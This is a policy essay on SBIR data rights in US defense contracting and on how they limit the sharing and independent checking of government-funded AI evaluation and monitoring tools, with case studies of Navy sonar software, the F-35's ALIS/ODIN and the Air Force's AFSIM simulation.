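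If an agency spends $150,000 on Phase I of a monitoring tool, $1.8 million on Phase II and $20 million of its ordinary budget on Phase III, it will have paid nearly $22 million for software it cannot publish. If it had instead spent the $20 million on a new tool from a firm outside the program, it would normally have unlimited rights in that tool.

The protection also continues after the related product reaches the market. A commenter on the 2024 rule wanted the SBIR clauses to stop applying at that point, but the Department of Defense refused because the policy directive contains no such limit.

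SBIR protection also extends to subcontracts. If a large contractor building a drone hires a small firm to adapt the firm's SBIR-funded monitor to the drone's navigation model, the subcontract is Phase III work, even if the large contractor has never had an SBIR award. *Rights in SBIR or STTR data*, part of the official DFARS Procedures, Guidance, and Information (PGI), describes a very similar case. According to the guidance, the SBIR clause should have been in the contract from the start or added later, and it governs the government's rights in the small firm's work.

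The panel's paper describes agencies that require government purpose rights in everything a large contractor delivers. The contractor cannot pass that requirement on to an SBIR subcontractor, and the clause forbids it to use its power to award contracts as "economic leverage" to obtain the rights. The agency may therefore receive a drone whose parts it can give to any repair firm, except for the software that checks whether the AI works as intended.

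Small firms sometimes find the protection hard to enforce. The panel noted that only the main contractor, not a subcontractor, can appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over defense contracts. Its industry members also worried that if a firm merged SBIR code with other government-funded code, the government would get government purpose rights in the combined product unless someone kept the SBIR part separate. They thought that job would fall to the small firm.

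### From five years to twenty

Under the older DFARS text, *Contracts under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Program*, protection ended five years after the firm completed the project. The government then had unlimited rights and could publish the software. An optional version of the clause let the government give up its right to publish if officials thought the contractor would distribute the work better without competition from a government edition.

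Firms could extend the five-year protection period by winning follow-on awards for the same line of work, a practice that the Department of Defense's *SBIR/STTR Regulatory Update Snapshot* calls "daisy-chaining". A firm with a steady run of these awards could keep its first program closed indefinitely.

The Small Business Administration's 2019 policy directive replaced this with a single period of 20 years, and the Defense Department adopted the new period by class deviation in 2020. Pillsbury's *DoD SBIR Data Rights Changes*, a law firm's commentary, lists the main effects as a fixed term, no extensions, and government purpose rights instead of unlimited rights once the term ends. The department asked for early comments on a formal rule in August 2020, published a proposal in December 2022, and issued the final rule on 18 December 2024, which took effect on 17 January 2025. Crowell & Moring's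 *Final DoD Rule Codifies 20 Year SBIR Data Protection Period* points out that the 20-year period had by then applied for more than four years. The final rule also removed the optional version of the clause on publishing.

A worked timeline with an invented firm and dates shows how the fixed period runs when a firm builds one tool under several awards. The tool monitors the commands that an AI agent issues.

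| Code | Award under which the firm wrote it | Protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Command reader | Phase I, 1 May 2021 | 1 May 2041 |
| Risk scorer | Phase II, 1 September 2022 | 1 September 2042 |
| Alert screen, and a rewritten part of the risk scorer | Phase III, 1 June 2025 | 1 June 2045 |

Under the Phase III contract, the firm delivers the whole tool again, including the unchanged command reader, but this does not restart the command reader's 20-year protection period. In an example in the DFARS PGI guidance, a firm delivers data under a 2021 contract and identical data under a later one, and the 20 years still run from 2021. When a firm modifies its earlier work, the old portions keep the old period and the new portions get a new one. The risk scorer in the table therefore has two end dates, and someone has to keep records of which lines belong to which contract.

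From 1 May 2041 the agency could give the command reader to another contractor for government work, but it would have to wait until 1 June 2045 to do the same with the complete 2025 version. Meanwhile the firm would probably keep revising the tool under further Phase III contracts, each with its own 20-year protection period, so the version in use would nearly always contain some protected code.

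The agency never gains the right to publish any of it just by waiting. Anyone who received the code in 2045 would still be bound by the usual nondisclosure terms. (Awards from the Department of Energy are different: when the protection ends, the government gets unlimited rights.)

If the firm had started in 2016, the old clause would govern its early code, even if it delivered that code again today. According to the PGI guidance, the firm can keep extending the old protection period for as long as the project remains incomplete, which makes the end date unpredictable. The government gets unlimited rights when the period ends, so the 2016 code might one day become public. The 2021 code will become public only if somebody with the right to publish it decides to do so.

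The change's effect on sharing depends on what happens to the firm. If the firm keeps winning follow-on work, the new rule at least sets a date after which other government contractors can use the old code. If the firm drops the project, the new rule is worse for sharing. Under the old rule, a test harness completed in August 2024 and then abandoned would have become publishable in August 2029. Now the agency would have to find whoever owns the code and ask permission to publish it. If the firm had closed and sold its assets, the buyer might have no interest in AI testing, and the sale would not count as a public release.

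### What contracting officers can and cannot do

In its 2024 rule, the Department of Defense explains that contracting officers may not require bidders to give up SBIR data rights and may not reject a bidder "solely" because of them. Suppose an agency hopes to publish a monitoring tool and receives two bids, one offering SBIR-funded software and the other offering unlimited rights. The agency cannot require the first firm to offer unlimited rights too.

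Officials may, however, consider how the restrictions would affect the government's ability to use or share the software. Several commenters objected that this implied permission to reject a proposal over SBIR rights. The department replied by pointing to the express ban on rejecting a proposal solely for its restrictions. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since an official who marks a proposal down for its restrictions and also finds a small technical weakness has not rejected it solely for the restrictions. But an agency with a documented plan to share a tool with ten laboratories surely has a legitimate reason to prefer software it can share. The earlier panel paper read the law more strictly, concluding that an agency could not count SBIR data rights as a factor at all when a large contractor's bid included an SBIR subcontractor.

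The government can get wider rights mainly through a special licence. Under the codified DFARS text, *Rights in SBIR or STTR data*, the government and the firm may negotiate one only after the contract award and only by mutual agreement, and the government may not make an award conditional on such a licence. As in ordinary contracts, they can agree to nearly anything above the minimum licence. They can also change the protection period.

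This prevents the agency from bargaining before the award, when its position is strongest. After the award, it can bargain with only one firm, which already has the contract. The agency also cannot withhold the next contract as leverage, because a Phase III award is itself an SBIR award and the same ban applies.

The agency can offer to pay the firm for wider rights, though the firm could refuse. According to the panel's paper, agencies may negotiate "appropriate and reasonable compensation" for these rights after the award. An agency should probably ask for less than the source code. For example, it might pay $50,000 for permission to publish the scoring method, the test results and 100 sample questions. Outsiders could then check the reasoning behind a score, and the firm would keep the program it sells.

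### What the April 2026 reauthorization changed

The legal authority for both programs expired on 30 September 2025. Congress's *Public Law 119–83* (2026), signed on 13 April 2026, restored it until 30 September 2031. The act does not change the 20-year period, the permanent government purpose rights, the ban on bargaining before an award or the list of items with unlimited rights. It mentions data rights only once, listing "Phase III data rights" among the subjects on which the Small Business Administration must train contracting officers.

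Training could increase or reduce sharing. Officials who understand the rules may stop asking small firms for rights they cannot lawfully demand. They may also learn that they can negotiate a licence after the award, which some presumably don't know.

Other parts of the act affect data rights indirectly. Agencies must develop model contracts for all three phases. The General Services Administration must update the federal contract database to show whether a contract is Phase III and whether contracts outside the program use SBIR-funded technology. When officials record a follow-on contract, they must include the number of the relevant earlier award. If they do this properly, a researcher asking why an agency will not release a monitoring tool could at least find out whether SBIR money paid for it and roughly when the protection began.

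The act may also increase the amount of protected software. It created "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million for firms that have had a Phase II award and can match the money with funds from private investors or other government programs. *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Wiley, says the awards should help firms turn Phase II prototypes into products in use. The act treats the awards as Phase II agreements, so the usual SBIR protection should cover the software that firms write under them. A company could use such an award to build a large AI testing platform, and the government would have restricted rights in all the new code.

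### Two firms with SBIR contracts

On 8 January 2026, Striveworks, a software company in Austin, Texas, announced that the Army had selected it to test and evaluate AI models under a Phase II award. The company was to integrate its existing evaluation service further into Army systems. According to Intelligence Community News' *U.S. Army awards Striveworks SBIR Phase II*, the service compares models in real time and analyzes metadata to find hidden weaknesses. (Metadata here would be information about each test case, such as the time of day at which a camera took a picture. A model that looks accurate overall may turn out to fail at night.)

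Judging by other Army awards, this one was probably worth about $2 million or less. The U.S. Army's *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy* describes AI contracts worth up to $2 million that let firms skip Phase I. The U.S. Army's *Army invests nearly $50 million in artificial intelligence and machine learning* reports that 26 firms shared nearly $50 million in another round, an average of about $1.9 million each.

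The contract terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which restrictions Striveworks asserted, what it had to deliver or whether the Army negotiated a special licence. If the standard rules apply, software that the company wrote for the Army under the award would be SBIR data, protected for 20 years. The evaluation service existed before the award, so the Army probably uses the older code on the company's commercial terms. Neither arrangement would let the Army publish the service.

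Three months later, Striveworks (2026) announced a $70 million agreement that gives up to 950,000 defense personnel access to its technology over two years. OrangeSlices AI's *DoW awards $70M IDIQ to AIOps leader Striveworks to Scale AI Deployments* (2026) reproduces a contract record that lists the Army as the funding department and shows one bidder. The agreement could be a Phase III award, which agencies may make without competition, or an ordinary purchase of commercial software from a single seller. If it is a Phase III award, SBIR protection would cover any new code written under the contract. The company's commercial licence would set the terms of an ordinary purchase, except for any code that already had SBIR protection.

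The other firm is Arize AI, which sells software for evaluating and monitoring AI applications. Intelligence Community News' *Arize AI earns AFWERX direct-to-Phase II SBIR contract* reports an Air Force contract of about $1.2 million for 12 months of research and development. The work concerned "AI engineering capabilities" for NIPRGPT, a chatbot the Air Force built for its unclassified network. That description is broader than testing, and it is unclear how much of the money went to evaluation or monitoring. The terms of this contract are not public either.

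Both companies have also voluntarily published some evaluation code. Striveworks released its Valor library as open source, and Arize publishes the source code of its Phoenix tool. A firm may do this whatever its SBIR contract says, because it owns the code. Public code can attract users who later pay for the full product, so firms sometimes have a commercial reason to publish it. But the firm chooses which parts to release, and it is unlikely to release the Army's own test questions and results. Outsiders can't tell how much the public code overlaps with what the military uses without seeing the contracts.

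### The case for the protection and the case against it

Small firms argue that they could not take the financial risk without SBIR data rights. Mary Delahunty is a lawyer at the small technology company Invocon and an officer of the Small Business Technology Council (SBTC). In *Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (ANPR) for DFARS Case 2019-D043*, Delahunty (2021) told the Defense Department that many SBIR firms have fewer than twenty employees, and that their founders "operate in the red, taking no salary, willing to mortgage their homes".

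Her letter focuses on how easily such firms lose their rights by accident. It cites a dispute over night vision goggles in which a company lost its data rights partly because it failed to put the SBIR legend on a prototype. It also reports that large contractors repeatedly misunderstand the SBIR clause and many government contracting officers do not know the program. SBTC asked the department to delete the rule that gives the government unlimited rights to unmarked deliveries. The department kept the rule, along with the six-month period for correcting a mistake. It argued that markings and lists of restrictions protect small firms by showing exactly what the government must not disclose.

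Critics can accept these arguments and still ask why the protection has to be so broad, since taxpayers bear much of the financial risk of an SBIR project, at least during the contract. Government purpose rights from the first day would already stop rivals from selling the firm's product commercially, and would let university laboratories rerun a test for the government under a nondisclosure agreement.

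Government purpose rights could hurt small firms because government purposes include competitive procurement, and the government is the main customer for many SBIR firms. An agency with these rights could give a small firm's testing harness to a large contractor and invite that contractor to bid for the next version. The small firm would keep its exclusive right to sell to private buyers, but there may be none, and it could lose the government sales it was counting on.

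In Delahunty's letter, SBTC proposed that even after the 20 years, the government should be able to disclose SBIR data only to the advisers who support its management of a program. That would have permanently kept the data from competing suppliers and most independent laboratories. The department did not adopt the change.

The panel's paper also reports a complaint from government officials, who found it hard to show SBIR technical data to large contractors that might want to use a small firm's invention in a bigger program. The restrictions can therefore hurt the small firm too, by hiding its product from possible customers. The paper says the usual solution is for the large contractor to sign a nondisclosure agreement directly with the small firm.

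That solution works because both sides hope to do business. It is less likely to work for a researcher who suspects that a harness misses a serious type of failure. The firm gains little by giving her the code and may lose contracts if she is right. Even if it agrees, the nondisclosure terms may stop her from publishing enough detail for others to check her work. SBIR data rights therefore hinder independent criticism more than they hinder cooperation between suppliers.

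The length of the protection is harder to justify for AI testing than for most other technology. A sensor or radio may sell for 20 years, but test questions written for the AI models of 2026 will have little commercial value in 2031, and the government could release them then without helping rivals much. Source code can stay valuable for longer because a competitor could learn from an old version's design or build on it. A shorter period for test items and results would therefore cost firms less than a shorter period for code, and it would give researchers much of what they need to check a published score. The current rules allow this only if the firm agrees to it after the award.

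## The Navy's sonar software and the evidence on SBIR incentives

A submarine sonar upgrade called Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion is a useful case for examining small firms' claim that they depend on SBIR data rights, because a small firm built its central processor with SBIR support, and other developers could still add their own software to the sonar every year. (COTS stands for "commercial off-the-shelf".)

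In the mid-1990s foreign submarines became much quieter, and the US Navy realized it was losing its advantage in detecting them by sound. William Johnson, who led the Navy's sonar upgrade, wrote in 2004 that the usual response would have been a development program costing billions of dollars and taking at least 12 years. The Navy did not have the money. Carroll (2005) attached Johnson's article to his congressional testimony, *Experiences and Recommendations for Innovation and Defense Transformation*.

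### What Digital System Resources built

The Navy held an SBIR competition to choose one company to build a Multi-Purpose Processor, a set of commercial computers and software that processed the signals from a submarine's towed array. A towed array is a long line of underwater microphones that the submarine pulls behind it. Digital System Resources (DSR), which Richard Carroll had founded in 1985, won the competition. DSR was small only by defense standards. In *Prepared Statement of Mr. Richard Carroll*, Carroll (2001) told Congress that nearly 500 people worked there.

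Lockheed Martin was the prime contractor for the upgrade, according to *Navy Acoustics-Rapid COTS Insertion program heads list of successes at COTScon West* (Rhea, 2000). DSR could hardly have beaten a company that size for the whole sonar, but it only needed to win the processor, which the Navy had split off and put into a program for small firms.

After that first competition, DSR got at least some of its largest contracts without rival bids. In September 2000 the Navy announced in Commerce Business Daily's *Issue of September 6, 2000 PSA #2679* (2000) that it planned to buy more processors, plus 157,000 days of engineering work and materials, from DSR alone. MarineLink's *Digital System Resources Gets Contract* (2002) reported that the Navy added about $53 million of engineering work in February 2002, again without competition.

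Neither Johnson's article nor Carroll's testimony identifies which parts of the code DSR restricted. The 2000 notice describes the processors as SBIR Phase III work, so the old five-year protection should have applied. If the work the Navy ordered in 2002 had been the last, the government would have gained unlimited rights around March 2008.

### How other developers added their algorithms

Johnson's team put a layer of software called middleware between the sonar's applications and its hardware. A detection algorithm written for the middleware could run on different computers without a rewrite. The team also divided the applications into modules, so that one could change without disturbing the others. *Changes in Submarine Sonar* (Johnson, 2022) lists an open system based on commercial hardware among the program's objectives, so openness was the Navy's own goal and not a by-product of SBIR.

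*Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion* (Boudreau, 2006), a case study for the Naval Postgraduate School, describes four steps a new algorithm had to pass to get into the annual software release. First, reviewers surveyed algorithms from companies, universities and government laboratories and judged how useful and mature each one was. Second, developers of promising algorithms submitted them for testing on common data with common metrics. The data were real recordings from US submarine exercises and naval intelligence, because artificial data had done little to uncover problems. Third, an integrator combined the successful algorithms into a complete processing chain, which an independent group tested on real recordings while sailors tried it out. Finally, the same group tested the chain at sea.

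The work went quickly. In January 1999, the team started that year's release, which involved more than a million lines of code. It finished the laboratory evaluations in July and the sea test in November, and the submarine USS *Memphis* deployed with the new software in the summer of 2000.

The Navy was also careful about who judged the algorithms. Panels of sailors, algorithm developers and evaluators reviewed the results. Lockheed Martin integrated and installed the winning algorithms but had no part in choosing them. The Navy's undersea warfare center would normally have been the technical authority, but it had entered its own algorithm, so the program office led the engineering instead.

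The contractors still had to share information with competitors. According to Boudreau, the program worked out its intellectual property terms "on the fly". By 2006, most of the people involved thought a developer should have to make its rights available as a condition of competing. The Navy's contract guidebook of that year called it critical to get at least government purpose rights. People cite the program as an SBIR success, but it came to recommend contract terms that the SBIR rules forbid an agency to demand.

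### What produced the results

Johnson's briefing slides, which Boudreau reproduces, compare the old sonar with two of the annual software releases. Operators worked from recorded runs.

| Measure | Old sonar | 1998 release | 2000 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' detection rate | 23% | 49% | 87% |
| False alarms per run | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Time of first detection | Baseline | 9 minutes earlier | 27 minutes earlier |
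| Time holding contact | Baseline | 10 minutes longer | 25 minutes longer |

The other reported gains are harder to determine. Johnson reports a sevenfold increase in the performance of the towed array. An assistant secretary of the Navy said tracking range had increased by "up to" the same factor, and Boudreau gives that factor for processing capability. Carroll told Congress that processing capability had risen 200-fold. Johnson says processing costs fell 60-fold, while Carroll says development cost a tenth as much as for the old system and production a thirtieth as much. The most useful figure is probably Boudreau's ratio of nearly 5 to 1 for the cost of developing, producing and maintaining the sonar, though the Navy was still checking it when he wrote. All these numbers come from people who ran the program or sold to it, or from their briefings.

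Commercial chips would have produced much of the saving on processors no matter who supplied them. It is harder to tell how much SBIR data rights contributed to the rest.

Carroll had good reason to mention data rights if they had been decisive. When he testified in 2001, he chaired a trade association of small technology firms and was asking Congress to help them. He credited Navy leaders who took technical risks, removed conflicts of interest and kept competing alternatives available. He did not mention data rights then or in 2005. This is weak evidence that the rights were not decisive, since a firm whose rights are secure may not think to mention them. The rights may have mattered without leaving evidence, by preventing the Navy from giving DSR's code to Lockheed Martin and asking for a cheaper version.

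DSR's rights did little damage to sharing because the interface was open. Other developers needed to know how to connect to the system, but they did not need DSR's source code. A firm with a closed processor and a closed interface could have kept them all out.

The testing process probably accounts for much of the improvement in detection. The detection rate rose by 26 percentage points between the old sonar and the 1998 release, and by another 38 points between 1998 and 2000, when the new architecture was already in place. Faster computers and better training may have contributed to the second increase, but the Navy was also choosing new algorithms each year during that period by testing them against each other. Johnson attributes the improvement to competition "at every level", which fits the algorithms better than DSR's later contracts.

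SBIR helped by giving a newcomer, DSR, a way to get Navy work and by letting the Navy keep buying from it. The case can't show whether DSR would have taken part without the data rights, because it covers only one such company and the Navy changed many things at once.

DSR was also very unusual. According to the National Research Council's *SBIR at the Department of Defense* (2014), only about 1.5% of Phase II projects reported sales of more than $20 million. DSR's 2002 order alone was worth more than twice that. But at least one other SBIR firm worked on submarine sonar. A Navy SBIR success story describes how Progeny developed a signal processing system that moved to the Navy's submarine acoustics office.

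### Studies of SBIR awards

The best evidence on what an SBIR award does for a typical firm comes from the Air Force, which has run two kinds of SBIR competition at the same time since 2018. In a conventional competition, the Air Force specifies what it wants, such as an affordable and durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In an open one, firms may propose any technology they think the Air Force could use.

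In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) measured what happened to firms that won each kind of award. Better firms are more likely to win and would probably have done better anyway, so the study compares firms just above and just below the Air Force's funding cutoff, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the Air Force uses the scores to rank the proposals and funds those above the cutoff. Firms just on either side of it should be very similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award.

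The full dataset covers 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019, with outcomes up to early 2023. The main analysis uses 2,283 firms that applied in 2017–19 and had never won an SBIR award before.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect relative to the sample average | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | 69% | No positive effect |
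| Venture capital investment | +12 points | 178% | No positive effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | 79% | No positive effect |
| Highly original patent | +7 points | 194% | No positive effect |
| Another SBIR award | No effect | – | Increase |

Winning an open award raised a firm's chances of getting a defense contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points, which is a large effect given that about one firm in six in the sample got such a contract. The weapons company Anduril got its first US government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in defense contracts by the end of 2023.

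On average, conventional awards had no measurable effect on innovation or on the military's adoption of new technology, but they made firms more likely to come back for more SBIR money. The awards had no such benefits before 2018 either, so their poor results were not simply due to open competitions drawing away the good projects.

Open competitions attracted younger firms with less defense experience, which could have explained the difference. Howell and colleagues tested this explanation and found that open awards still had positive effects among firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions. They also found that conventional awards did more for patenting when the topic was less narrowly specified. The method is limited to measuring effects near the cutoff, although the results were similar across the wider sample. One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force. The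 *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2025.

In *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), a National Academies committee opposes restrictions on firms that win SBIR awards frequently. It compared firms that won defense SBIR awards with small firms that did research for the government without them. The SBIR firms did better at obtaining patents and venture capital, and those with at least five Phase I awards did better than those with fewer. The committee regards experience as an asset, whereas Howell and colleagues regard repeated awards as a sign that firms are becoming locked into the program.

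The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The committee's comparison cannot rule out that good firms win more awards because they are good. The Air Force study addresses that problem, but its main sample contains only firms that had never won, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a firm's tenth award. The Air Force study is the better guide to the average effect of a first award.

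The committee also found that defense SBIR firms receive more than $4 in other defense funding for every SBIR dollar. But most of that money seems to pay for further research, and the committee rarely found the department buying a finished product directly, as the Navy did from DSR. Some purchases may be missing because records are poor.

### Does data protection draw firms in?

None of these results isolates the effect of data rights. Winners of open and conventional awards got the same SBIR data protection, so it cannot by itself explain why one group did so much better than the other. Comparing winners with losers doesn't isolate the effect either, because winners get data protection together with money, a military contact and the right to noncompetitive follow-on contracts.

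The conventional results show that protection and money together are not enough to produce a useful technology, but protection may still be necessary. A firm making a replacement for silver paint may have little that a rival would want, but a firm with a promising commercial product may care a great deal about its data rights.

A more basic problem is that the Air Force data can't be used to test whether protection encourages firms to apply, because every firm in the data had already applied. To test this, researchers would need to see which firms stay away when the protection is weaker.

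An agency could test the effects of SBIR data rights by announcing 20 similar topics for AI testing tools, with the same money for each. Ten topics, chosen by lottery, would carry standard SBIR rights. In the other ten, the government would hold government purpose rights from the first day. The number and quality of applicants would show how much firms value the standard SBIR protection. Later sales would show whether it helped them, and the number of outside laboratories that ran each tool would show how much it limited sharing. Current law forbids this experiment, so Congress would have to authorize it.

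An agency could run a smaller version under current law. After making its awards, it could offer randomly chosen winners different sums for government purpose rights and record who accepted. If most firms accepted $50,000, the protection would be worth much less to them than their trade association suggests. The agency would not learn anything about firms that never applied.

Comparing SBIR contracts with ordinary research contracts would give a distorted result, because agencies use them for different kinds of projects. Representatives of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the National Academies committee that the agency uses an SBIR contract when it wants a company to keep its product available for a long time, and an ordinary contract when it wants to control the technology itself.

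The change from five to 20 years of protection is a poor natural experiment. The Defense Department adopted the new period in 2020 for its new SBIR contracts generally, which left no comparable group of new awards on the old terms. The pandemic and the spread of open competitions came at about the same time. Firms could already extend the five years through follow-on awards, so the change was smaller than it sounds for a successful firm. The new rule also changed what the government gets when the protection ends.

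It is also too early to see much effect. For example, a firm that won an award in 2020 and finished the project in 2022 would have been protected until 2027 under the old rule, so the new rule could so far have changed only the firm's expectations. The main Air Force sample cannot show the effect of the change because its firms applied in 2017–19, before the department adopted it.

Researchers could still compare technologies to see whether longer protection attracts firms. If it does, applications should have risen more after 2020 in fields where a design stays valuable for decades, such as sensors, than in fields where it becomes outdated within a few years. Researchers would need better records than the National Academies committee had, because no central database links a project's three phases. The contract records that the 2026 reauthorization requires may eventually help.

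The less direct evidence only modestly supports the claim. SBIR data rights were available throughout the 2010s, yet Bresler (2024) told Congress that most participants in the program were entrenched government contractors. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and interviewed some of them. Respondents found the Defense Department an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and preferred contracts that were flexible, negotiated and quick. Bowne also asked about intellectual property. A firm that wants to negotiate its terms presumably wants some control over its code, but that is different from needing a fixed 20-year term. Such surveys also record what firms say they want, which may differ from what would make them turn down a contract.

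### From sonar to AI evaluation

In the sonar program, DSR owned part of the product, but the Navy ran the tests and controlled the recordings, metrics and sea trials. DSR's data rights therefore could not prevent a rival algorithm from getting a fair test. By contrast, under an SBIR contract for an AI evaluation harness, the firm's protected software is the test itself, so anyone who wants to check a score or enter a competing model may need the firm's permission.

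An agency could preserve the Navy's arrangement by letting the firm keep its harness engine while the agency supplies the test items and scoring rules. The agency would also publish an interface through which any laboratory could add a test. Government employees could write the items, or the agency could buy them under a contract outside SBIR. The Navy's program kept both open and closed sets of recordings, which is similar to publishing some AI test questions and holding back the rest.

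However, the Navy shared its work within a limited group of contractors, laboratories and sailors, and did not publish its recordings for outsiders to check the results. The case supports sharing among an agency's suppliers much more than it supports open replication.

Another difference is that few private buyers want a submarine sonar processor, while a company that tests AI models can sell the same tool to banks, hospitals and model developers. Government purpose rights would not affect those sales. Howell and colleagues found that open awards had larger relative effects among firms outside the defense sectors, which suggests that a commercial market is a strong incentive in its own right. An evaluation firm that specializes in weapons or intelligence systems would have no such market, and its case for protection would be about as strong as DSR's.

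A sonar recording remains a useful test for as long as the recorded submarine is at sea, but contamination can make a set of AI test questions unreliable much sooner. The Navy's annual schedule of updates would therefore be a better model for AI testing than its stock of recordings. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2017) reported that the Navy was still regularly updating the sonar's processors and software, and an agency that wants reliable AI tests would likewise have to budget regularly for new questions.

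## What buying the rights changed: F-35 support software, AFSIM and TAK

The Navy could keep improving its submarine sonar without wide rights in every supplier's code because it controlled the interface and ran the tests. The managers of the F-35 fighter program had much less control over their software and repair data and are still trying to gain more. Two other defense programs have unlimited rights in their software but differ in how widely they share it. The Air Force shares AFSIM, a combat simulation that began at Boeing, with hundreds of organizations but not with the public, while the Army put a version of TAK, a mapping application for soldiers, on Google Play.

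### The F-35's logistics software

F-35 squadrons have long relied on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to plan missions, manage spare parts and track maintenance, but it has worked badly. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, listed problems it had reported over the previous five years: ALIS contained inaccurate data, units had trouble deploying with it, and its users received ineffective training.

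The government could not simply hire another company to fix ALIS. Defense Daily reported that Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, owned the data rights to the system. *The F-35 and the Captured State*, by the watchdog group POGO, traces this to contracts from nearly two decades earlier, which left the company owning the aircraft's design details and software code. Contractors usually keep ownership, but here the government apparently had neither a licence nor copies that would let another company take over the work.

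In 2020 the Defense Department announced that it would replace ALIS with a cloud-based system, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The program office said the government would hold the data rights this time. Defense officials testified that they had enough access to intellectual property and technical data to build ODIN properly. Diana Maurer of GAO told Federal News Network that she hoped this was true but that her office would have to check.

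By February 2026, GAO was describing ALIS as having been "renamed" ODIN. If much of the old code survives in ODIN, the promise about data rights may cover less than it seemed to. Moving old code to a new server does not change who paid to develop it, so the government would need to negotiate for wider rights in that code or pay someone to rewrite it.

The best-documented harm involves repair data for the aircraft, not the logistics code. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), officials said in 2023 that many planned projects to help military mechanics do more maintenance never started, because the data cost too much or vendor negotiations took too long. In 2025 GAO found that mechanics could not repair serious corrosion without contractor support because they lacked technical data.

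Missing data is at most one of many reasons for the F-35 fleet's poor condition. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time that US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44%. The program office's own review in 2024 found many causes, including too few spare parts, slow repairs and corrosion. Its recovery plan calls for $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031, and more than half of that would buy parts and repair materials. The plan includes some money for technical data, but GAO found that it did not solve the long-standing problem of access. That was the only problem from GAO's earlier reports that the plan did not address.

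Nobody seems to know what the missing rights have cost. In 2014 GAO recommended that the department work out which rights it held, which critical data it still needed and what the data would cost. The department agreed but has not finished 12 years later. In a related recommendation, GAO asked what intellectual property the Navy and Air Force would need if they took over support work from contractors. By March 2026 the department had set up teams to plan such transfers, and GAO rated the recommendation partially addressed.

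An agency that buys a monitor for AI agents could end up in a similar position. Suppose the monitor fails to flag commands that copy personal records to an outside server. If the agency has the source code and the right to change it, its own programmers can add the missing check. Otherwise the agency has to report the fault to the vendor and wait for a fix, or switch the agents off.

### How the Air Force obtained AFSIM

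The Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM) simulates combat involving aircraft, ships, satellites and other forces. Boeing wrote the first version, under a different name, to simulate enemy air defenses, and spent about $35 million of its own research money on it between 2003 and 2013.

Under the DFARS funding test, that money counts as private expense, so the Air Force could have expected only restricted rights, but it got unlimited rights by agreement. In 2011 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), frustrated with proprietary simulations it could not adapt, compared the available tools and chose Boeing's. Boeing transferred the software on those terms in 2013. The laboratory's published history gives no price, so it is hard to judge how good a bargain this was. Boeing probably had its own reasons to agree, since it kept using the software and its engineers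 already knew the tool its customer was about to adopt.

Boeing had already been working on the simulation for about a decade when the Air Force negotiated, but the laboratory did not yet depend on the tool and could have picked another one. The F-35 program, by contrast, has to negotiate with companies whose parts are already in more than 800 American aircraft.

AFRL gives approved users the full AFSIM source code because it disliked "black box" tools and wanted users to see the equations and assumptions behind a result. It also expected curious users to find errors. People make the same arguments for open evaluation harnesses. AFSIM is partly such a harness, since the laboratory uses it to test software that flies aircraft autonomously. Other institutions, such as the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, have adopted it for similar work.

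AFRL has also told companies that it will use AFSIM to evaluate their proposals. Bidders can therefore run their designs through the same simulation AFRL uses and object to any assumption in the code that puts them at an unfair disadvantage, which vendors judged on secret test questions cannot do.

Even with unlimited rights, the laboratory had trouble giving the code to companies. Government property rules let an agency lend software to a contractor only for work under a particular contract, and the contractor had to return it at the end. For example, the F-22 program could lend AFSIM to Lockheed Martin, but the company could not use it for its own research. The laboratory solved this with a newer kind of contract, an information transfer agreement, which does not tie the software to one program. The U.S. Air Force's *Information Transfer Agreement Enables AFRL Software Sharing with Industry*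 (2017) reported that 80 companies had received AFSIM this way by March 2017.

By late 2019 more than 275 government, industry and academic organizations had AFSIM, and the laboratory had trained over 1,200 users. According to DSIAC (2023), a defense information center, federal agencies can now get AFSIM free by signing a memorandum of understanding, and eligible defense companies can get it free by signing an information transfer agreement. In 2019 the laboratory had more than 40 developers and analysts working on AFSIM and expected to spend about $6 million a year on it.

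### Export control, distribution statements and security review

AFRL's handout *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022) calls AFSIM "DoD open source". Open source ordinarily means that anyone may obtain, change and redistribute the code, but nobody can get AFSIM without a signed agreement. The Air Force approved the handout, but not the software, for public release.

The government has the right to publish AFSIM's code, so Boeing's intellectual property does not keep it from the public. Other rules limit who may see it.

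Export control is the most serious of these. Both the unclassified and secret versions of AFSIM fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology. Anyone who releases either version without authorization risks a fine or prosecution. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. A university therefore has to set up an approved computing environment before receiving AFSIM, and a laboratory with foreign doctoral students may have to exclude them from the project. Several universities, including Purdue and Georgia Tech, have accepted the conditions.

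A distribution statement is a label that specifies who may receive a document or program. The defense office in charge of the material chooses it. Statement A allows public release, Statement C limits distribution to federal agencies and their contractors, and Statement D limits it to the Defense Department and its contractors. Unlike a data rights legend, a distribution statement can restrict material that the government owns outright. The statement can also change. In 2017 the Air Force said that AFSIM's distribution limits allowed sharing outside government only with industry partners, but two years later six universities had it.

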